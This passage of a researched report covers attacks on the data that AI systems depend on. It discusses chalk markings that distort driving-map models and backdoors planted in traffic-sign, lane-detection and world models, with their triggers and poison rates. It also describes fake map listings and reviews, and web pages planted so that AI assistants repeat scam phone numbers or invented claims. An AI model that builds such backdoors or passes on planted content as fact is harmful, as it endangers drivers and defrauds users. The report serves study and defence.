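MIRAGE can change all six camera images at once, which a person at the roadside can't do, so the researchers copied the main shapes onto a private road in chalk. The chalk affected the model in both tests, though not quite as intended. The removal test was aimed at road edges, but both edges stayed on the map and a lane divider disappeared instead. In the other test, a false crossing and a fragment of road edge appeared.

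MapTR also makes many such mistakes without an attack. It missed at least one road edge or divider in 97.5% of 6,008 unaltered nuScenes samples, although most of the errors were minor. A company that copied every car's local map into its shared map without checking it would soon have an unusable map, so it has to compare drives even if nobody attacks it. Shadows move and chalk washes away, so comparing drives from different days should remove many of these errors, but it would not remove a solid false sign that stays in place.

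An attacker could also send false reports without altering anything at the roadside. *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (2024), a survey, warns that a group of vehicles could trigger a false update by submitting false data about one area. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes the same risk from invented drivers with false positions. None of these mapping studies documents a real case of someone poisoning a fleet's HD map, but they aren't surveys of incidents, and a company could correct such an error without announcing it.

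### Backdoors that an ordinary object can trigger

Poisoned training data can also leave a backdoor in a model. The model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Unlike the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, the trigger doesn't need a computed pattern, because the model learned to link the trigger to the wrong answer during training.

*BadNets* (2017) demonstrated this with a detector for US traffic signs. The researchers pasted a small yellow square, or a picture of a bomb or a flower, onto training images of stop signs and changed the labels to "speed limit". The trained models labelled 90.3% to 94.2% of stop signs bearing one of these triggers as speed-limit signs. On ordinary signs, their average accuracy was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a clean model, so a normal test would probably not have revealed the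 backdoor. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office. The model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, though this result comes from a single photograph.

The backdoor partly survived when the researchers retrained the final layers of a poisoned model on clean images of Swedish signs. The retrained model's accuracy was 74.9% on normal signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A developer who adapts a model downloaded from someone else can therefore inherit its backdoor.

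Later researchers replaced the pasted pictures with triggers that could plausibly appear in the scene. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) used seven everyday objects as triggers for face recognition, with 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers and no digital editing. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) used mud and traffic cones and reported that a real cone misled lane detection in four driving scenes. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), the trigger is the way other vehicles move.

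To activate a backdoor, a physical trigger has to resemble the one in the training data. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) found that backdoors trained on a trigger with a fixed position and appearance became far less effective when either changed. Attackers can reduce this problem by varying the trigger during training.

Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026), in *BadDreamer*, put a backdoor into the other kind of world model, a learned simulator that predicts the next frames of a driving video. Their trigger was an oncoming delivery rider in yellow. They edited the rider into the first four frames of some training clips but not into the next four, so the model learned that such riders disappear. In tests with the trigger, it predicted a future without the rider 92.5% of the time. In 86.2% of these tests, the rider was missing from the prediction and the separate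 driving module, which they had trained only on clean routes, chose to keep going when it should have slowed or stopped.

### How many poisoned examples are enough

In experiments on text, the success of a poisoning attack depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

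Image models have generally required more poisoned data. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) used models trained on at least 1% poisoned images because lower rates generally fail, and even at 1% some attacks worked only 40% to 70% of the time. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), image triggers that did poorly at 1% worked consistently at about 5%. Shuai and colleagues also poisoned 5% of their data, or about 1,400 of 28,130 clips.

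These results don't contradict the finding about text. The image studies varied the poisoned share of datasets of a fixed size, so they don't show whether the same number of poisoned images would still be enough in a much larger dataset, which is the important question for a carmaker with an enormous store of recordings.

Theory suggests that a low share is possible at a price. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculate how strong a trigger has to be, $\alpha$, when a fraction $\pi$ of the data is poisoned:

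$$\alpha\propto\pi^{-1/2}\ \text{(fixed features)}\qquad\qquad \alpha\propto\pi^{-1/4}\ \text{(learned features)}$$

If an attacker poisons a hundredth as much data, the trigger must be ten times as strong for a model with fixed features, but only about 3.2 times as strong for a model that learns its own features, as modern networks do. The derivation uses a single artificial neuron and the experiments use small images, so these figures are at best a guide for driving systems.

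Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that one poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor in some simple models. But their attacker can freely choose the numbers that make up that example. Someone who can only place objects in front of a camera has much less control over the data.

### The labels are the obstacle

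Suppose someone puts yellow stickers on 300 stop signs, and a carmaker's test cars record all of them. Annotators will correctly label each sign "stop". A model trained on those images learns that a stop sign with a yellow sticker is still a stop sign, so the attacker has made the model harder to fool with that sticker.

Most backdoor studies avoid this problem by giving the attacker access to the data. *BadNets* changes the labels. *MOBA* (2025), which uses a coated metal plate as a trigger for LiDAR, deletes the label of the object that the model is meant to miss. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) keeps the annotations correct but assumes a malicious data vendor or annotation service that can insert poisoned images. *BadDreamer* needs no false labels, since the later frames of the video serve as the correct answer, but it needs a rider to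 vanish between frames, which doesn't happen on a real street. In these cases, the attacker would plant the backdoor through the training data and use the street only to trigger it.

In *Bait and Switch*, Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) found a way to poison a model by changing only the surroundings. In a driving simulator, they placed electronic billboards beside traffic lights while a car's traffic-light classifier was being retrained for a new town. The billboards showed a dog when the light was green, a cat when it was red and a fish when it was yellow. Every label was correct, but the classifier learned to rely partly on the animals. The researchers then changed which animal appeared with which colour.

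Accuracy fell from 98.25% to 77% when billboards stood at only 3 of the 37 lights during training, and to 85% when the test billboards stood at different lights from the training ones. With billboards at all 37 lights, it fell to 33.89%.

This is good evidence that honest labels don't guarantee safe training data, but the attack would be hard to carry out in a real town. The attacker has to know where the training drives will take place, control screens beside the lights and synchronise them with the signals, then do this again after the car is in service. The three lights also supplied a lot of the data, about 3,000 of the 37,200 training images if every light contributed equally. A system that crops the image tightly around the traffic light before classifying it might never process the billboard.

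The obstacle is lower if no person checks the labels. Suppose a sticker makes most of a fleet misread a stop sign as a speed limit, the shared map stores that reading, and the developer uses the map to label new training images automatically. Images of the stop sign with its sticker would then be labeled "speed limit", the combination that *BadNets* had to create by hand. None of these studies tests this route. It would require a sticker that already fools most of the fleet, and enough signs with that sticker to teach the next model the same mistake.

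## How do fake businesses and reviews get onto public maps?

People can put a false shop on a public map without visiting the street because map services accept business information from almost anyone. The services check new listings, but the usual checks show only that someone can collect mail at an address or answer a phone number. Most of the public evidence concerns Google Maps, since Google has let university researchers study its suspended listings, publishes yearly removal totals and has sued some of the people it accuses.

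### How a listing is built and verified

Google builds its map listings from crawled web pages, data licensed from other companies, contributions from users and business owners, and its own contact with businesses. Any of these sources can introduce a false detail. The detail can also spread beyond the map, because Google shows its listings in search results and on other companies' websites, and uses AI to summarise a place's reviews from the past year.

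*Pinning Down Abuse on Google Maps* (Huang, Grundman and colleagues, 2017) describes how owners registered a business in 2014 and 2015. The owner entered a name, address, phone number and type of business, and Google mailed a card with a code to the address. The owner then entered the code to prove they had received the card. If the business was already on the map but had no registered owner, a person could claim it with a code from an automated call, provided Google had the phone number from a source it trusted. A human or automatic reviewer then checked the listing before it appeared.

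Google now also asks many owners for a video showing the surroundings, the premises or equipment, and evidence that they run the business. Faking a video is harder than collecting a code from a postcard. But a plumber who works from a van can film little besides the van and some tools, which an impostor may also own.

### Invented premises, stolen profiles and false numbers

The simplest fraud is to invent a business and give it somebody else's address. In May 2026 the US government and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a company near Chicago, for allegedly posing as thousands of local repair firms. The suit followed an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgments, and Other Relief* (2026), one "electrician" had the address of a Texas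 doughnut shop, and a heating firm had the address of the fountain in an Illinois town square.

The company allegedly used more than 7,600 phone numbers with local area codes, and most calls went to staff abroad, who charged $49 to $149 for a visit or a membership and then looked for a contractor willing to take the job. In many cases nobody came. The complaint alleges that the company has deceived well over 100,000 customers since 2018. Olshan's *DOJ and Illinois AG Target Alleged “Fake Local” Lead Generation Scheme*, a law firm's summary, puts the number of invented profiles at more than 15,000. These are allegations, but one customer who drove to the electrician's premises to demand a refund found the doughnut shop there.

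An impostor can also take over the profile of a real firm. A map service may create a profile from other data before the owner registers, and whoever claims it first can control its phone number and website. Huang and colleagues also describe impostors who applied to manage the listings of restaurants and hotels, then phoned each business and tricked an employee into revealing the code on Google's postcard. Customers still got their meal or room, but they ordered through the impostor's website, and the impostor took a commission on each sale.

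Scammers may be able to divert a business's calls without controlling its profile. *Looking For A Business On Google Maps?* (Williams, 2026) reports that scammers were allegedly adding AI-generated pictures with false phone numbers to the listings of real businesses. The official number on the listing stays correct, but a customer may dial the one in the picture. The evidence so far is thin, consisting of a LinkedIn post by a search-marketing specialist, who counted more than 150 suspicious pictures, and a similar warning on Google's help forum in May 2026. Neither shows how many people called a false number.

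These pictures may avoid one of Google's newer protections because they don't change a business's name, address or phone number. In April 2026, the company began emailing verified owners about important edits to their profiles before the edits went live (Samantaray, 2026, *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps*).

### Reviews for sale, and reviews as threats

An invented business needs reviews that appear to come from real customers. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a study for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes an open trade in fake reviews. Businesses recruit reviewers through platforms such as Facebook and pay them with commissions or free products, and specialised websites coordinate people or bots to post reviews. In Singapore, the competition regulator accused one man of supplying fake reviews to about 100 businesses. AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram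 reviewers* (2026) reports that the alleged service included AI-written reviews and a dashboard where clients could manage their ratings.

The Premium Home Service complaint shows that such reviews can work even when they are careless. In or around January 2024, a reviewer called Lance Smith gave five stars to 29 electrical firms in cities across the United States, all allegedly invented by the company. One firm's reply thanked him as "James", and the company's customer database contained no Lance Smith.

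Fake reviews also hide real complaints. Ten honest one-star reviews and forty fake five-star reviews average 4.2 stars, and one of the company's customers said he probably wouldn't have hired a firm rated below 4. Forty fake reviews per profile is realistic. Google's *We're taking legal action to stop fake review scams* describes a 2023 lawsuit against a man over more than 350 fake profiles and more than 14,000 fake reviews, or about 40 per profile.

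Some attackers extort genuine firms by posting a burst of fake one-star reviews and demanding money to remove them. PPC Land (2026) points out that even a short burst can push a firm down the local search results, because Google considers the number and quality of reviews. Samantaray says that when Google detects a sudden spike, it will remove the fake reviews, alert the owner, temporarily stop accepting new reviews and post a notice explaining why. The pause presumably blocks honest reviews too.

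### Why locksmiths suit the fraud

A person locked out at night is likely to call the first locksmith who seems to be nearby. The locksmith comes to them, so they never see the business's premises. They learn the real price only after the work is done, when a stranger is standing at their door. *Is Google Finally Taking Some Action?* (2025), in the trade publication Locksmith Ledger, describes callers who are quoted a price such as $19 by phone and then billed hundreds of dollars. Few people need a locksmith often, so a dishonest one loses little by angering a customer.

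Map search adds another incentive to invent businesses, because people look for a tradesman near them. A single technician with a van can answer calls for dozens of invented shops, each close to a different group of customers. A restaurant gains nothing from this trick because its customers have to go to the listed address.

Google calls such trades "duress verticals", according to CBS News' *Google finds 10,000 fake listings on Google Maps*. The report says Google began investigating after a Texas business complained that an unlicensed locksmith was impersonating it. Google found more than 10,000 illegitimate listings, some for invented firms and others for real ones whose profiles had been hijacked. Leader (2025), in *New ways AI helps keep business information trustworthy*, adds that the group posed as real locksmiths to take over unclaimed profiles.

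In March 2025 Google sued the owner of two companies in Maryland. In the court filing quoted by Locksmith Ledger, Google accuses him of creating fake listings and reviews and of selling information about the people who responded to them. He could therefore profit from a listing without doing any locksmith work. PacerMonitor (2025) lists the suit as a breach-of-contract case. Google doesn't accuse him of making all 10,000 listings in the wider network it says it uncovered. The investigation started with a complaint from a competitor, and Google's automatic systems had apparently not connected the listings before then.

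### What researchers found in Google's data

Huang and colleagues conducted the main academic study measuring fake listings. Three of them worked at the University of California, San Diego, and four at Google, so the study was only partly independent of Google. They examined every listing that owners had registered through Google's business service and that appeared on Maps between June 2014 and September 2015. They counted a listing as abusive if Google had suspended it before January 2016, and found more than 100,000 such listings.

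Locksmiths made up 25.7% of the suspended listings worldwide and 43.9% of those in the United States. Many impostors had passed the postcard check by renting mailboxes, using one address to verify tens or even hundreds of listings. They then moved the listings elsewhere, because Google didn't send a new postcard when owners corrected an address it couldn't read. One locksmith verified at a parcel shop in White Plains, New York, appeared on the map in a small town in North Carolina.

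The table compares suspended locksmiths in the United States with those still active.

| Sign | Suspended | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Verified at an address with ten or more listings | 31.2% | 0.8% |
| Moved to another postcode after verification | 80.4% | 9.7% |
| Published an internet phone number | 90.6% | 33.7% |

None of these signs proves that a listing is fake. Lawyers and accountants also share office addresses, and where 11 to 100 listings had used the same address, 66.2% of them were not abusive. Google responded by limiting how many businesses could register at one address and requiring businesses to verify again after moving a long distance. *Keeping fake listings off Google Maps* (Grundman and Thomas, 2017) reports that these changes reduced fake listings by 70% from their June 2015 peak.

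According to the same post, fewer than 0.5% of local searches lead to fake listings. The study's 0.5% was a share of impressions (the times a listing appeared in someone's results), averaged over every kind of business in the United States. On an average day, 42.7% of American locksmith listings were ones Google eventually suspended, and these received 11.1% of locksmith impressions. In West Harrison, New York, they made up 83.3% of the locksmiths in search results.

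Counting impressions can also overstate the harm. Restaurants received 47.1% of all abusive impressions, although their customers usually got what they ordered, while locksmiths received only 1.7%.

In *Spam In, Garbage Out* (Blumenthals, 2017), the local-search specialist Mike Blumenthal objects that the 0.5% covers only the fakes that Google caught. He is right, and Huang and colleagues state the same limit. Blumenthal also argues that they wrongly assumed every listing was equally visible. That criticism applies only to a separate estimate of how common fakes were, because the 0.5% comes from recorded impressions.

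Blumenthal's best evidence is from San Diego. When Google introduced stricter verification for plumbers there in November 2016, 89% of their listings disappeared from view. Blumenthal assumes that most were fake. Some may have belonged to real plumbers who failed the new check or never completed it, but we can't tell how many from the percentage alone.

### What the removal totals leave out

Since 2017 the main regular source of numbers has been Google itself. Leader gives the totals for 2024 and Samantaray those for 2025.

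| Google's action | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews blocked or removed | More than 240 million | More than 292 million |
| Edits to places blocked (in 2024, blocked or removed) | More than 70 million | 79 million |
| Fake business profiles removed (in 2024, removed or blocked) | More than 12 million | More than 13 million |
| Accounts barred from some or all posting | More than 900,000 | More than 782,000 |

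Review removals rose by about 22% and profile removals by about 8%. Either rise could mean that there was more fraud, that Google caught a larger share of it, or that Google changed how it counted. Its wording for edits did change, from "policy-violating" for 2024 to "inaccurate or unverified" for 2025, which could include honest mistakes.

Comparisons over a longer period are even less certain. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Maps Blocked 292 Million Reviews & Removed 13 Million Fake Profiles* (2026) lists 20 million fake profiles for 2022 and 12 million for 2023, but Google told CBS News that the 2023 figure was about a million higher than the year before. The two sets of figures must measure different things, perhaps because only one includes failed attempts to register a profile.

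A fake listing also doesn't harm people searching the map if Google blocks it before it appears. In the data that Huang and colleagues studied, Google had blocked 84.7% of abusive registrations before anyone could see them. If the proportion in 2025 was similar, about 2 million of the 13 million profiles were visible for some time, though Google hasn't published how many it blocked before they appeared.

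Google's removal totals don't measure how many fakes remain. If Google removes 13 million profiles, its total is 13 million whether it misses 1 million fakes or 10 million. To estimate the number missed, someone would have to investigate a random sample of live listings. Huang and colleagues explain that this is hard because street photographs go out of date and can't confirm a suite number, and an investigator may have to hire a locksmith to find out whether he is dishonest.

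They also don't measure how long fakes last. Suspended listings in the 2017 study had stayed up for a median of 8.6 days, but that median excludes listings that Google never caught, because they have no suspension date. Suppose that 100 fakes go up on the same day. Google removes 90 of them after 9 days, and the other 10 stay for a year. The 90 are visible for 810 listing-days and the 10 for 3,650. Google has removed 90% of the fakes, but the other 10% account for 82% of the listing-days. Premium Home Service allegedly operated for about eight years, although the complaint doesn't establish how long each of its profiles lasted.

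Mistaken removals are missing from the totals as well. Huang and colleagues assumed that there were very few, because owners could appeal and had at least four months to do so. They didn't measure them. Their own figures show how easily a strict rule could hurt honest firms. If 42.7% of locksmith listings are fake, and Google removed every locksmith with an internet phone number, the share of removed listings that were really fake would be roughly

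$$\frac{0.427\times0.906}{0.427\times0.906+0.573\times0.337}\approx0.67$$

Relying on a single sign like this would remove one genuine locksmith for every two fakes. Google would use several signs together and make fewer mistakes, but honest firms look most like frauds in the trades where fraud is most common. Locksmith Ledger complains that locksmiths have to fight Google both to get real firms listed correctly and to get scammers removed.

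Google has said that explaining its methods in much detail would help scammers avoid them. That is a fair reason to keep the detection rules secret, but it doesn't explain why Google couldn't publish the number of successful appeals or the results of an outside audit of live listings.

### Fake reviews and the law

The FTC's rule on reviews took effect on 21 October 2024. It prohibits a business from writing or selling a review that misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the business or what their experience was. A business also may not buy such a review about itself if it knew or should have known that the review was false. Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $53,088 per violation, so a few hundred false reviews could in principle cost a company millions of dollars.

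However, these provisions concern reviews, and an invented shop with no reviews wouldn't break them. In the Premium Home Service case, the government therefore relies on an older law against deceptive business practices for the false addresses and on the new rule for the reviews. Lance Smith's reviews date from before the rule took effect, so the new penalties presumably can't apply to them. The complaint alleges that Premium Home Service kept producing fake reviews after it received the FTC's demand for information in February 2024. FOX 9 reports that Minnesota has filed its own suit against the company.

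Google's lawsuits have had some success. Mealey's *Injunction Issued Against Website User Accused Of Posting Fake Google Reviews* (2025) reports that a federal judge in California permanently barred a man from creating reviews on Google's services. The judge granted part of Google's request for a default judgment, which a court can issue when a defendant doesn't respond, so there was no trial to test Google's evidence.

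In November 2026 the fashion retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million to settle FTC claims that included suppressing negative reviews, according to Newsroom America (2026). This is the largest recent American settlement involving reviews, though it didn't concern maps. The claims also covered late shipping and misleading statements about supply chains, so the payment wasn't for the reviews alone.

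The United Kingdom's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 banned fake reviews and undisclosed paid reviews from April 2025. It also covers businesses that hide negative reviews. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can find that a company has broken the law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. Google had already promised the CMA in January 2025 that it would improve its handling of fake reviews and penalise businesses that benefit from them, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

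The CMA first examined more than 100 review publishers and wrote to 54 of them to urge changes, which 90% made. In March 2026 it opened its first five review cases under the new law (CMA, *Fake and misleading reviews*). These include investigations into whether the funeral company Dignity asked staff to praise its crematoria and whether the delivery service Just Eat inflated restaurants' ratings.

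All five cases were still open in October, when Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, promised an update in the coming months. Since April, the CMA had imposed more than £11.8 million in fines in other cases. None of the five cases involves an invented business on a map.

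## How do false listings and web pages become an AI assistant's answer?

Many AI assistants look things up before they answer, so someone can change an answer without tampering with the model by planting a false web page or map listing where the assistant will find it. This can lead an assistant to give out a scammer's phone number, for example.

### From a question to a single answer

The assistant first decides whether to search the web. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI answers to people seeking advice, found that when searching was optional, GPT-4o-mini searched for 3.6% of questions and GPT-5 for 20.0%. Without a search, the model answers from its training, and a page published after that training can't affect the answer.

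If the assistant does search, it turns the question into a query, and a search engine finds pages that may be relevant. Software then ranks passages from those pages. One common method converts the query and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compares them:

$$s(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the list for the query and $d$ is the list for a passage. A score near 1 means the query and the passage are close in meaning. The model receives the highest-ranked passages along with the question and writes one answer from them.

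The score measures relevance, so a false passage can score highly. Suppose a traveller asks for the phone number to change a flight. The airline's own page tells customers to use its chat service and scores 0.6. A stranger's forum post gives a false phone number "for flight changes" and scores 0.9. The post ranks first and is the only passage that offers a phone number.

In an ordinary list of search results, the traveller would have seen that the number came from a forum, that the airline's own page didn't mention it, and perhaps that other posts gave different numbers. A one-sentence answer with a number leaves all of this out. It may also turn "I called this number and it worked" into "the number is", so the reader no longer knows that the claim rests on one person's word. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* found that AI answers consistently weaken first-person testimony, even in Reddit Answers,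 a tool that draws on users' posts on the discussion site Reddit.

A website's reputation can mislead a ranking system when it wouldn't mislead a person. Google generally assumes that a page is of similar quality to the rest of its site. A scam page on a hacked university website may therefore benefit from the university's reputation, while a person would wonder why a university is publishing an airline's phone number.

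How much an assistant depends on strangers' posts varies with its search tool. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) examined three agents that search repeatedly to write a report. Between 16.7% and 23.4% of the pages they retrieved came from sites where users write the content, and more than half of those came from Reddit. That is about one such page per question for the agent OmniThink, which retrieves 5.9 pages on average, and five to seven for STORM, which retrieves 28.4. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* required GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 to search, and only 7 of their 4,170 citations pointed to Reddit. The first study counted retrieved pages and the second counted citations, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a false Reddit post could reach some assistants and hardly ever reach others.

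### Answers drawn from a map

Fake listings on Google Maps can now reach people who never look at them. In March 2026 Google introduced Ask Maps, which answers questions such as where to charge a phone without queueing for coffee. According to *How we're reimagining Maps with Gemini* (Daniel, 2026), it analyses information on more than 300 million places, including reviews from a community of more than 500 million contributors. Search Engine Journal says users get a single answer with a visual map instead of links or map pins.

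Other companies can build on the same data. Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Maps in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a service that connects Google's Gemini models to Maps, so that a hotel's chatbot, for example, can recommend a nearby restaurant. The model can use details such as a place's address, opening hours and "review insights". If a shop bought its reviews, those insights will presumably summarise them.

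Google requires developers to show the Maps sources immediately after the text they support, though the app may collapse them until the user taps. The rules are looser for voice assistants on devices without a screen, which must announce at first use, and then at least every six months, that their answers may include information from Google Maps. The detailed sources appear in a companion app.

These links let a user check that the assistant copied the listing correctly, but they are much less useful for checking whether the shop exists, because they lead back to the listing or to one of its reviews. Neither of Google's documents reports how often a fake listing appears in an answer. The service depends on the same removals that keep fake listings off the map, and these leave some trades, such as locksmiths, much more exposed to fakes than others.

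### Phone numbers that lead to scammers

In 2025 Alex Rivlin, a Las Vegas real estate executive, wanted to book a shuttle to a cruise ship in Venice. He couldn't find a customer service number in Royal Caribbean's app, so he searched Google and called a number he says was highlighted in an AI Overview, the generated summary that Google shows above many search results. The person who answered knew the shuttle's price and pickup points, and Rivlin agreed to pay $768. Two fraudulent charges appeared on his card the next day. He cancelled the card and got the charges reversed.

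The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025) explains how such numbers usually get into answers. Scammers post on review sites, message boards and other websites that their number is a company's helpline, and if enough pages repeat the claim, Google may suggest it. The newspaper's reporter and Mike Blumenthal, the local-search specialist who had criticised Google's figures on fake listings, searched for the number Rivlin was given. Both Google and ChatGPT gave it as the helpline for other cruise lines, including Disney and Princess. This check is better evidence than Rivlin's account alone, because it didn't depend on his memory of what he had clicked.

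Aurascape, a company that sells security software for AI, reported a wider campaign in December 2025. An assistant gave its researchers a scam number when they asked for the official Emirates reservations number, and gave the same one for British Airways. AI Overviews showed several more scam numbers. The scammers had planted material on hacked government and university sites, and in YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews. In some tests the assistant gave the correct number but drew on pages that contained false ones.

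Aurascape's announcement gives examples but no rate, and the company profits from concern about AI. Independent confirmation is mixed. CYJAX, another security company, found more than 154 fake support pages for 14 airlines, but it was studying search engines, so its findings confirm that fake pages were planted but not that AI assistants repeated them. Gizmodo tried a few questions and couldn't get a fake number. In September 2026, three Israeli researchers who had built a system to detect such campaigns counted 374 targeted brands, according to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026). The Washington Post's test remains the best confirmation from a source with no security product to sell.

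The Israeli researchers also reported their findings to OpenAI, which closed the report as "not reproducible" because a model's answers vary from one query to the next. But an answer that varies can still do harm. Suppose a scam number appears in 2% of answers. If 10,000 people ask, about 200 of them get it. A tester who asks 20 times has a

$$0.98^{20}\approx 0.67$$

or 67% chance of never seeing it. Gizmodo's failure to find a fake number therefore says little about how common they are. The same arithmetic counts against the security companies, because a screenshot of one bad answer doesn't show that many people received it.

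The reported losses are harder to attribute to AI than headlines suggest. Couch-Friedman (2026), in *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results*, describes a traveller who called what she thought was Swiss International Air Lines and signed an authorisation for $4,500, which American Express blocked. She called the number "Google displayed", which could mean an AI answer or an ordinary result. Tech Edition (2025) reports that a 65-year-old man lost more than US$3,000 after he searched Google for the call centre of Swiggy, an Indian food delivery service, but does not say that the number came from AI. Couch-Friedman, who helps travellers in disputes with companies, says she regularly works with people who have lost thousands of dollars after calling false numbers that Google recommended, but nobody has published a total for such losses.

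In a much larger alleged fraud, AI answers mainly helped to ease suspicion. The FBI accuses two men in the United States of taking about $1.3 million from at least 26 women, partly by presenting one of the men as a player for the San Francisco 49ers football team. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a court document saying that some victims looked him up online, and that search engines and AI "occasionally stated" that he was a real 49ers player. These results repeated his own social media posts, so the women who checked his identity, as people are advised to do, got no independent confirmation.

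### How Google and OpenAI responded

Google told The Washington Post that it had acted on several of the false numbers and was working on broader improvements for "rarer queries like these". It reworded its spam policy for websites in May 2026, according to Corbeels (2026) in *Google AI Spam Policy*. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* explains that attempts to manipulate AI answers in Google Search can now explicitly count as spam. (AI Mode is Google's conversational search.) The policy also lists fake contact details for a business as an example of fraud.

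The rule gives Google grounds to demote or remove an offending page once it finds one, but Couch-Friedman was still reporting scam numbers in AI Overviews and AI Mode in late October. Google also told the Israeli researchers that misleading AI answers were "out of scope" for the programme that pays people who report security flaws. That exclusion is defensible for a programme about software bugs, but it gives outside researchers less reason to look for planted numbers.

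The assistants in Aurascape's report had retrieved the scam numbers from the web, so their answers can change once the page disappears from the search system. In Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers*, David Brumley of the security company Bugcrowd warns that AI "can't unlearn bad data", which applies to training data rather than retrieved pages. OpenAI said that many of the pages behind the false cruise number had apparently gone, and that ChatGPT's information can take time to update. However, Globes reports that archived copies continue to supply the false numbers after websites delete the originals.

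### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested how easily he could plant a false answer in AI assistants. He published a page on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, and put himself first with 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. The work took about 20 minutes, according to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app, AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating his claim. Anthropic's Claude didn't, although Gizmodo notes that it may just have been slower to pick up the page.

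Germain also invented a group of traffic police famous for hula-hooping. When he described them in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the interviewer searched for them during the recording, and the AI Overview named his fictional officers. Germain didn't publish a count of failed attempts, so the experiment shows that planting an answer can be easy, but not how often it works.

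Nobody had written about either subject before Germain did. The search consultant Lily Ray, who gave him the idea for the test, calls this a "data void" in BuzzStream's *AI Search Tactics That Will Bite You Later with Lily Ray*. If a model reads five passages about Plato, a false one has to outrank an enormous number of honest pages to be included, and the model can still compare it with the other four. When the subject is hot-dog-eating journalists, the false page is the only account available, so the model has nothing to compare it with.

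This also limits the attack, because hardly anyone searches for hot-dog-eating journalists. The void disappears once other people write about the subject. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published her own page naming herself champion, but the assistant she was trying to fool still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because his BBC article and several blog posts had by then repeated his claim, even though the BBC article explained that it was false. Gizmodo later found that Google no longer named any champion and that ChatGPT, when pressed, called the story misinformation.

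Even well-known companies, such as airlines and cruise lines, often create a void by making their customer service numbers hard to find. Rivlin had looked in the app first. The Swiss customer found that the number on her ticket was disconnected, and she had waited more than an hour for the airline's chat. Swiggy has no helpline, so any number an assistant gives for it is wrong. Few people ask each rare question, but a scammer can reach more people by targeting hundreds of them, which may explain why the campaigns cover so many brands.

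### Companies that put themselves first

Germain's page was a joke version of a common marketing technique, in which a company publishes a list of the "best" products in its field and ranks its own first. He cites a study in which ChatGPT used such a list as a source for about 44% of questions asking for the best product in a category. He also found that a cannabis gummy brand had got AI answers to describe its products as "free from side effects", and that some AI recommendations for gold retirement accounts came from press releases.

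In *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, Ray describes testing 100 queries for business products on three dates between April and June 2026. According to SEO Day's *Self-promo listicles*, 80 of the queries produced an AI Overview, and the overviews cited self-promotional lists 323 times. In 224 of those cases, or 69%, Google didn't recommend the company that had written the list. Ray argues that the list can then help competitors, because the model takes their names from it.

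By October, Lily Ray was reporting that companies were missing from 83% of the AI answers that cited their self-ranking lists, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*. She also found that citations of such lists fell by 38%. Ray believes that Google changed how its AI treats these lists. Both figures are consistent with that, although they may not count the same thing. Rijo also points out that consultants like Ray sell help to companies that Google has penalised.

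Ray's figures describe what Google showed and can't separate the effect of a list from the merits of the company. A low rate of recommendation therefore doesn't show that the lists fail. If Google would have recommended only 10% of these companies without a list, a rate of 31% would be a large gain. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to publish lists for some companies chosen at random, then compare how often the assistant recommends those companies and the rest.

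The same problem would be more serious if the assistant could also buy or book things. Rivlin became suspicious when he saw an unfamiliar company name on his card charge. A shopping agent would need an explicit check for such a name, or it could pay the wrong company before anyone read its answer.

### False facts and hidden instructions

In all of these cases, false information was enough to mislead the assistants without a hidden command. Germain's page contained a false fact, and the models treated it as they would a true one. Aurascape likewise notes that the phone numbers worked without any attempt to override the assistants' rules.

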